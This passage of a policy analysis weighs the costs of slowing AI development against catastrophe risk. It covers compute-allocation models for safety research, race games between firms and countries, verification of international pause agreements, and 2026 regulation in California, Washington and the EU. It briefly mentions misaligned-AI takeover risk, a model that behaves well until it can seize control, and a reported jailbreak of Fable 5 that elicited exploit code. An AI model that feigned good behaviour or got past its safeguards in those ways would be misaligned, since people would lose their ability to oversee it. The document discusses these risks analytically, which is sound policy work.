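The main inputs are one group's judgments, and nobody has measured them. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the year of permitted delay come from an example by Lifland and colleagues, who say they are highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to align. Gan adds assumptions, such as the compute shares.

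Many people would start from a lower risk. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and the surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though for different periods and outcomes.

Gan finds that the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 don't change when the starting risk falls to 25%, 10% or 5%, because the ceiling falls in the same proportion as the hazard. The final model is therefore always 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. A government might prefer to keep the original ceiling, and the last column of the table shows how much less it would then need from safety research. The figures below the first row are scaled from Gan's results.

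| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Gan's ceiling, hazard per month | Chance left by "learn, then replay" at 0.69 productivity | Minimum productivity if the ceiling stays at 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 8% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 2% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.6% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.3% | 0.11 |

In each of the first three columns, customers lose 13% of five-year services. Accepting that loss reduces risk by 67 percentage points if the starting risk is 75%, but by less than 5 points if it is 5%. Many governments would still accept that loss to avoid a 5% chance of losing control of AI. But someone who expects the lower risk should look for a policy that sacrifices fewer services, and could accept the looser ceiling that makes one possible.

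Slower development would change customers' losses more than the rules' feasibility. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, research would need to be only 0.50 times as productive as assumed for any rule to work, and 0.59 times as productive for "learn, then replay" to work. But customers would go without service for 48 months and lose 43% of five-year value.

### Who should give up the compute

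Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses the same scenario but considers a much smaller sacrifice. The government limits how much service customers may lose and asks whether the extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

In the main case, customers may lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the compute shares stay constant, that is enough to raise the safety share from 5% to almost 15% and lower the customers' share from 45% to about 35%. Capability research keeps its 50% share, so no model is delayed. Using more of the safety compute early in the period works better than a constant share, because safety knowledge gained early protects people from more of the later models. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower.

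The next table compares the policies from both papers, assuming research is as productive as Gan supposes. The comparison is rough because the papers make different assumptions about how companies use their compute once development is complete.

| Policy | Delay | Loss of five-year service value | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | None | 75% |
| Extra safety compute from customers, mostly early | None | 0.4% | 51% |
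| Cheapest "learn, then replay" | 7.5 months | 4.1% | 8% |
| "Learn, then replay" with a full year of learning | 12 months | 13% | 2% |

Giving up the first 0.4% of services lowers the risk of catastrophe by 24 percentage points, from 75% to 51%. Moving from there to the version of "learn, then replay" that gives up the least takes another 3.7% of services and lowers the risk by 43 points. Extending the learning to a full year takes almost 9% more and lowers the risk by only 6 points. A government could therefore start by moving some customer compute into safety research, which wouldn't delay new models. But a 51% chance of catastrophe is still terrible, so anyone who believes the 75% figure should want to go much further.

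Taking compute from capability research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available once development is complete. The delay can be short. In Gan's scenario, halving capability research's share of compute would postpone completion by only about four months, because compute keeps growing.

Taking compute from capability research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers if customers would get less than 63.5% of all compute after completion. Otherwise, taking it from customers causes the smaller loss. The result also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute. Gan cites accounts in which Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than paying customers, and concludes that taking compute from capability research would cause the smaller loss in that case. But that 73% includes safety work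 and other uses, so capability research's share is smaller and the conclusion is less secure than it looks.

### Measuring what safety research achieves

All of these results depend on the rate of 8.3% a month, which Gan derived from a guess rather than from observations of safety research. Lifland and colleagues guessed that a good system of risk assessments could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that improvement as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, and calculates how productive the research would have to be. But Lifland and colleagues expected their system to work partly by making companies choose safer designs, monitor their models and withdraw those that misbehaved, so the rate may overstate how productive the research is.

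A modest change in the guess would reverse the main result. If the system reduced the risk only to 60%, the model's fitted rate would be 3.6% a month, and companies would need at least 31 months of learning under the same ceiling. They have 30, so no rule could keep both promises.

To choose a rule, a government needs only good evidence that the productivity of safety research is above a certain level. Evidence that it is at least 0.69 times what Gan assumes would make the joint promise possible, and evidence that it is at least as high as Gan assumes would lower the cost to customers from 13% to 4.1%. Spending public money on measuring this productivity could therefore prevent a great deal of delay.

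Researchers could test part of this question by taking a safety method developed on an older model and trying it on a newer one. If the method cut attempted sabotage by 50% on the old model and by 29% on the new one, it would have kept about half of its value in Gan's units, because two successive 29% reductions roughly equal one 50% reduction. Repeating this over several generations of models would show whether learning first is sensible or the knowledge loses its value too quickly. Using testers who do not know which models received the safety training could make the comparison fairer.

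Even with such results, it would be hard to estimate how much the risk of catastrophe had fallen, because a method that halves cheating in tests may do nothing about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to take control. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside companies could help by recording serious failures in real use, which would show whether failures become rarer as safety work increases. But the records would provide little evidence about a kind of failure that has never happened.

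Lifland and colleagues recommend that companies and the government try a safety share of 5% to 20% now. Companies would publish most of the work, so outside researchers could check which methods still work from one model to the next. If several companies started with different shares, the results might also show how much extra compute helps safety research, a figure Gan had to assume. A trial near 5% would hardly delay development, because Anthropic's safety work already used about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, according to Gan.

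## How rivalry between companies and countries changes the balance

A year spent on safety research could do the world as a whole more good than harm and still leave a company or country that takes the year alone worse off. It would bear all the losses from its own delay, while a less careful rival could still cause a catastrophe. Anyone considering slowing down therefore has to predict how rivals will respond.

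### A game with two countries

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to describe the view that countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is at least as capable as the most competent people at every mental task.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 2 each |

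Countries A and B both prefer mutual caution, which gives each of them 3, to a race, which gives each of them 2. But if B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing, and if B races, A gets 0 by being cautious. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If mutual caution is worth 5 to each country instead of 3, it is stable, because a country that breaks away gets only 4. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that is cautious alone still gets nothing. This game is a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on trust. If p is the chance that the other country will be cautious, the expected payoff is 5p from caution and 4p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so caution is better only when p is above two-thirds. If being the only cautious country were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one-half.

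Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that the real situation is a stag hunt, because racing is more dangerous and winning less valuable than supporters of a race suppose. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar case with probabilities. In his example, extinction has a 50% chance if your country alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if only the rival does, and 10% if neither does. If you value a world led by your country at 1 and extinction at 0, rushing alone is worth 0.5. Mutual caution is worth more than that as long as you value a world with shared leadership at 0.56 or above. But if the rival is certain to rush, building superintelligence first lowers the risk and gives you the better outcome.

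Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, which may be wrong. A government that puts the risk at 1% in every case will race even if its rival is cautious, and may see no reason to sign an agreement. Evidence about the danger can therefore change governments' incentives as much as a treaty can, provided both sides believe it.

### More teams and more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

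Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = µ/(e × n)

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Twice as many teams, or twice the enmity, halves the level of safety.

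The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ set to 2, so differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as cutting all safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

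Chance of disaster.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams have a reason to take more risks when they know they are weak or close in ability to a rival. The difference between the last two rows is less robust. With µ at 1, two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own ability and 42% if they know everyone's. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, public knowledge more often reduces the danger, because teams that discover they are far apart in ability compete less.

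### What the 2026 models change

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as something a team simply chooses. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. They also find that competition is dangerous. In their model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

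They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while they invest billions in going faster. A common rule would free them from a race that none of them can leave on their own.

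The effect of compute policy on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but with few firms it also makes AGI safer, because they spend part of the increase on safety. With many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A tax on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in a market of three or four companies, if that is below the critical number, which nobody has estimated for the real industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from a binding promise to go slower, since its rivals should respond by slowing down too. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would have this effect only if competitors believed that it would last.

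In both of these models, firms do not watch and respond to one another during the race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The firm wants to continue while the chance of disaster in that month is below 3%, and to stop once it is higher. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past this point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm doubts that its rival is rational enough to stop.

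Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that firms can pause and restart development and that safety research advances at a steady speed. Disaster is possible only when the most capable model exceeds what safety research can handle. The firms always race if the danger is low and keep to the pace of safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. For example, if profits would grow by 4% a month in a race and by 2% at the safe pace, both firms prefer the safe pace once racing carries a risk of disaster above about 2% a month.

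These results are encouraging about cooperation, but the firms would still accept a chance of disaster of nearly 2% a month, or nearly 21% over a year, because they count only their own lost profits. Even if they trusted and observed each other perfectly, they would stop much later than the public would want.

Newer work mostly reverses the older finding that information about rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt it to take more risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can respond to what it sees, and hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Transparency doesn't always help in the newer models, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. The newer models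 are still closer to the situation regulators face, since companies release AI systems and change their plans many times a year.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. Their position in the race and what had happened in earlier rounds influenced their choices more than the maximum risk did. An unsafe choice endangered only the participant who made it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat the risk of a catastrophe that everyone would share.

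### The claim that American rules would hand China the lead

US law can bind competing American companies but not Chinese ones. Koonin (2026), a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, concludes in *Regulating AI Development* that rules which slow Western companies without slowing others equally are "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". Koonin expects democracies to obey an agreement openly while authoritarian states treat it as optional. The country that leads in AI would gain advantages in intelligence, cyber operations and military planning.

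The argument that rivalry justifies continued AI development is strongest if powerful AI is near, if the first country to control it could dominate the others, and if China is trying to get there first. But it is doubtful that the first country could dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that domination may require being far ahead, and that a country falling behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it.

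The claim also depends on how much time the United States can spare. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. These are forecasters' judgments, and comparing the models each country has released can't establish the size of the lead, because companies also have unreleased models that may be more capable.

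The second figure is larger than the first because a follower learns from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the follower makes progress through its own research and by closing a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, for instance by copying published methods. Once the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy. If a is the speed of the follower's own research, G the gap and d the share of it that copying closes each month, catching up takes

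ln(1 + d × G/a) ÷ d months

If catching up takes 12 months, a four-month lead implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from the leader, a six-month lead implies 80%, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. These percentages are calculated from the two judgments about the lead, and nobody has measured them directly.

### Three replies, and the answers to them

Supporters of restraint reply first that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, can help a follower catch up. They mention accusations that one developer distilled a competitor's model through ordinary access to it, but these accusations don't show how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

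If Gan's figures are roughly right, this is a strong reply to the fear of being overtaken. The follower's own research would run at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability, so the leader could stay ahead while using less than 1% of its compute for capability research. But at that pace the chance of a catastrophe in either country would still be 72%, compared with 80% when both race, because the follower keeps advancing with weaker safety research. And if China has more independent ability than Gan assumes, the time to spare shrinks quickly. A rival that started six months behind with the same compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything.

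The second reply is that a lead helps only if a country uses it. In Gan's scenario, a leader that pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If better security halved the rate of copying, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the chance would fall to 18%.

Carlsmith responds that a lead provides only as much extra time as the length of the lead, which may be very little if everyone is racing to get one. Theft could also erase it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, the fifth of which would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Gan's low figures also rest on the strong assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger for both.

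How a country uses its lead also matters. Gan finds that when the follower races, minimum compute shares of 5% for capability research and 25% for safety lower the worldwide risk from 80% to 41%. The risk ceiling raises it to 97% and the lag on research models raises it to 87%, although both make the leader's own models safer. These two rules slow the leader mainly near the end, so the follower catches up when models are most dangerous. A government that tested the rules only on its own companies would miss this increase in worldwide risk.

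Third, China has its own reasons for caution. A system that escaped human control would threaten Chinese people as much as Americans, and China is planning its own AI law. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investment showed it was racing to AGI. If he was right, Americans who say the two countries are racing could help to start a race.

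That evidence is more than a year old, and a government can hide a programme or change its mind. Koonin expects countries to be more tempted to break an agreement as AI becomes more decisive in war. China's interest in avoiding a catastrophe is a reason to negotiate, but an agreement would still need a way to check what China does.

### What an agreement could add

An agreement would let both countries slow down without either falling behind the other. In Gan's scenario, a joint pause of 12 months leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer, because a leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months or be overtaken. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%, but if finishing first does not remove the danger from the other country, the chance is 79%.

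Gan then asks whether two countries would keep such an agreement. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances without an answer, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With them, a country caught in time gets only 1.0, because its rival restarts. Cheating then stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught is at least

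(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

This requirement is surprisingly low, but it depends on governments calculating as they do in the model. A government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding.

Inspectors also have less time to find a secret programme as the pause goes on, because the countries keep adding compute and a programme that starts later would catch up faster. Finding it sooner takes more inspections, and each country will pay for them only while the agreement leaves it better off than a race, which is worth 1.0.

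| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections | Would both countries stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The agreement lasts until month 18.9. If restarting takes two months, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of inspections would extend it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost would prevent it from starting. If both countries also had to do the same safety research, and could verify this, it would last until month 25.5. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than any of these durations.

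Gan's payoffs are illustrative and assume milder risks than his scenario does. In the scenario, a race is so dangerous that a country would rather keep waiting than restart after catching its rival cheating. The rival knows this, so inspections deter nothing at first. The agreement works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race easier to survive, until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, there is less to gain, and at the same inspection cost the agreement lasts only a few days. These dates deserve little weight, but the finding that inspections have to get faster or cheaper as compute grows is useful.

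Under an agreement, people in both countries would also still have to wait for better medicines and other products. Gan's model subtracts only 0.2 from each country's payoff for pausing. If it subtracted 0.45, mutual restraint would be worth 2.25 instead of 2.5, and the agreement could not start at the inspection cost he assumes. This supports Koonin's view that doctors, farmers and software developers who want better AI would make a long pause hard to sustain politically.

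### Whether inspectors could check

Koonin's main doubt is about verification. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and special materials that inspectors can find, but a data centre used to train an AI model looks much like one used to forecast the weather. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and researchers publish many of the methods. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that also raise doubts about whether traditional arms control suits AGI.

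His argument is convincing for small models, but weaker for frontier AI, which needs thousands of specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that countries declare how they use their large computing facilities and that inspectors check whether permitted work accounts for all of it, so that they would not have to recognise a forbidden training run from outside. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons was. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes research on the subject as still at an early stage. Better algorithms may also let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips, so verification methods that work now could stop working.

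Some strategists instead propose mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow a race for a while, but warn that an attack on the wrong data centre could lead to war, even nuclear war.

Koonin prefers narrow agreements, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. These would hold back few useful products, so countries would have less reason to cheat. But such agreements would not slow the development of more capable models or reduce the danger of losing control of them. Governments can pursue narrow agreements while preparing for a broader one. Baker recommends developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a partial inspection system that countries could quickly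 complete if they decided to. Both would cost public money without delaying any models.

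## How governments have struck the balance

While a broad international agreement is still only a proposal, governments are deciding for themselves how far to restrict AI and how much to spend on making it safer. They have rarely estimated the cost of delay before deciding, and some have published no cost estimates at all.

### California's veto and the lighter law that followed

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by very large AI models. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025. Most of the details below come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank.

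| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, operators of computing clusters, auditors | Developers | Developers |
| Main models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations in training, costing at least $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations, from developers with revenue of at least $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
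| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | Required | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Same as SB 53 |
| Report a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No |

SB 53 left out the duties in SB 1047 that were most likely to delay a model's release. SB 1047 would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and would have required a yearly outside audit of its compliance. Under SB 53, a company must publish a safety plan and follow it, but it decides what the plan contains. This costs little and need not delay a release, but it gives Californians no assurance that the plan is good enough.

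In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of actual risk. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He did not quantify the compliance cost, the delay or the risk.

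The objection about small models is sound, but SB 53 doesn't resolve it. The law keeps the same compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so a dangerous model from a small company still isn't covered. By public estimates from May 2026, only three models exceeded the compute threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, since companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. The biggest change between the two bills was in the burden on large companies, many of which had fought SB 1047.

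The veto also left California without a law for another year. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, called this an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate press release. But Newsom used the time to commission a report from AI experts, which came out in June 2025. It recommended openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and testing by outsiders. Legislators wrote the first two into SB 53. In July they added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote.

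New York's legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits after fierce opposition. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires them, SB 315, so researchers may be able to compare what the audits cost there with what they find. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills have failed, while those closer to what companies already do have become law.

### How a light-touch federal policy came to delay releases

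The Trump administration came into office promising to remove obstacles to AI. In December 2025 the president set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. His officials became more worried about frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then spoke of releasing such models only after they had been "proven safe".

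Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump said he did not want to threaten the American lead over China.

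On June 2 he signed a milder version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency to decide, using classified tests, which models have cyber abilities serious enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but officials shortened the period after lobbying, according to a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order does not estimate the cost of the testing or the waiting, and it leaves agencies to pay for the work from whatever Congress gives them.

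The order also rules out using that section to require licences for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market by other means.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. Officials had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On June 12 the department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

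The administration said it feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions two other explanations in circulation. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the directive was part of the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models.

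Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8.

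The order's promise not to require licences did not prevent any of this, because the promise covers only one section of the order and does not affect export-control law. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the directive an unprecedented use of that law, since it restricted only the use of a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. OpenAI's delay did not depend on that legal question, because the company agreed to a request. But it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only".

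The administration had avoided a formal review process partly to prevent delays. When officials became worried about a particular model, they had no agreed standard for judging it and no procedure for appeals, so they used the strongest tool available. Even so, the delays were modest. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the public at least 12 days late. If companies had used the whole 90 days in the earlier draft without doing their own testing at the same time, each model could have arrived three months late. The light-touch policy may therefore have caused less delay than the alternative Trump rejected, but companies and customers could not plan for the delays.

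### What the June withdrawal cost and achieved

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million of them each lost $1 of value while it was unavailable, the total loss would be $200 million, equal to the value of 20 statistical lives or 20 years of CAISI's present budget. A dollar may be too high for people who hardly used the model and still had Anthropic's older ones, and far too low for a company that had built a product on it. The government could have asked Anthropic for usage figures and made a much better estimate.

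The safety gain is disputed. The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several older and rival models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable alone protected hardly anyone. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it. The government's letter to the company did not explain the concern in detail either, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

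Before Fable came back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Users will face these extra blocks for as long as the filter is unchanged, even though the controls that led to it lasted less than three weeks.

The government gained more from Anthropic's promises about future models. The company offered earlier access, staff to work alongside official testers, and compute for government research. This could speed up the next review and save public money. But American officials and Britain's AISI had already helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and the government still acted late, so the next company will also need to know what result would lead to a ban.

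People abroad lost out too. The European Union lost its offer of access to Mythos within days of securing it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a reason not to depend on a single supplier. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models overseas. Leicht told Axios that Chinese models could be an attractive back-up for some purposes, but that no country is close enough to the United States in chips and data centres for this to worry the administration much.

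Chatham House objects, more fundamentally, that blocking a model just before release does not slow frontier development, because the developer already has the model and can go on building the next one. The June measures therefore delayed benefits to users without giving safety researchers the extra time that supporters of pacing want. The measures could still have made sense as protection against misuse if defenders had used the delay to repair dangerous flaws. But the ban on foreign nationals also excluded cyber defenders and testing institutes in allied countries.

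The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy is suing to obtain it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. In his Center for American Progress article, Conner points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election. He has no evidence that they have done so, but secrecy would make it hard to find out.

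### What Congress might do instead

Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would go further than any state law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises its terms from reporting by Reuters:

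- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes.
- The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe.
- A company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- The law would override state AI laws.

The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests and how much power the government should have. Those decisions would largely determine how much the rules held back AI development. The government would rarely block a model if it had to prove in court that the model was dangerous, but if a company had to win its case before releasing a model, the lawsuit might delay the release longer than the testing.

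The leading companies disagree about this power as well. OpenAI's June blueprint would let developers decide whether to release their models, while Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law. Amodei, quoted by the legal scholar Rozenshtein, also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

By the end of September the Senate talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could take up a bill only after the November elections. The elections may have made a bill more likely but not easier to enact. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes that members of the new Congress want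 strict rules but will have to get them past a president who prefers light ones. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

A national law could reduce compliance costs by replacing different state laws with one. For frontier models, though, the saving may be small. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, but the frontier laws in California and New York are already similar. Companies would save more if Congress also blocked stricter state laws in future, but the public would lose important protection if the national law turned out to be weak.

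### The European Union postpones its rules for high-risk AI

The European Union changed course by publicly amending its AI Act. Negotiators agreed on the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, on May 7, 2026. Parliament endorsed them on June 16 and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted them on June 29, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm Cooley sets out the Act's new dates.

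| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
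| Enforcement powers of the EU AI Office | August 2026 | No change |

The main reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. This is a strong reason, because without them companies could not know how to show that they complied. But the amendments took effect only on July 27, six days before the original deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had already spent some of the money the delay was supposed to save.

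The estimated saving of up to €429.5 million a year no longer applies exactly, because the final law differs from the Commission's proposal. Lawmakers refused to drop the requirement that companies register systems they have themselves judged not to be high-risk, but they simplified the procedure. They also reworded the duty to train staff in AI. The proposed change to that duty accounted for more than half of the expected saving. Cooley's view is that companies' obligation is much the same, although they now have less to prove.

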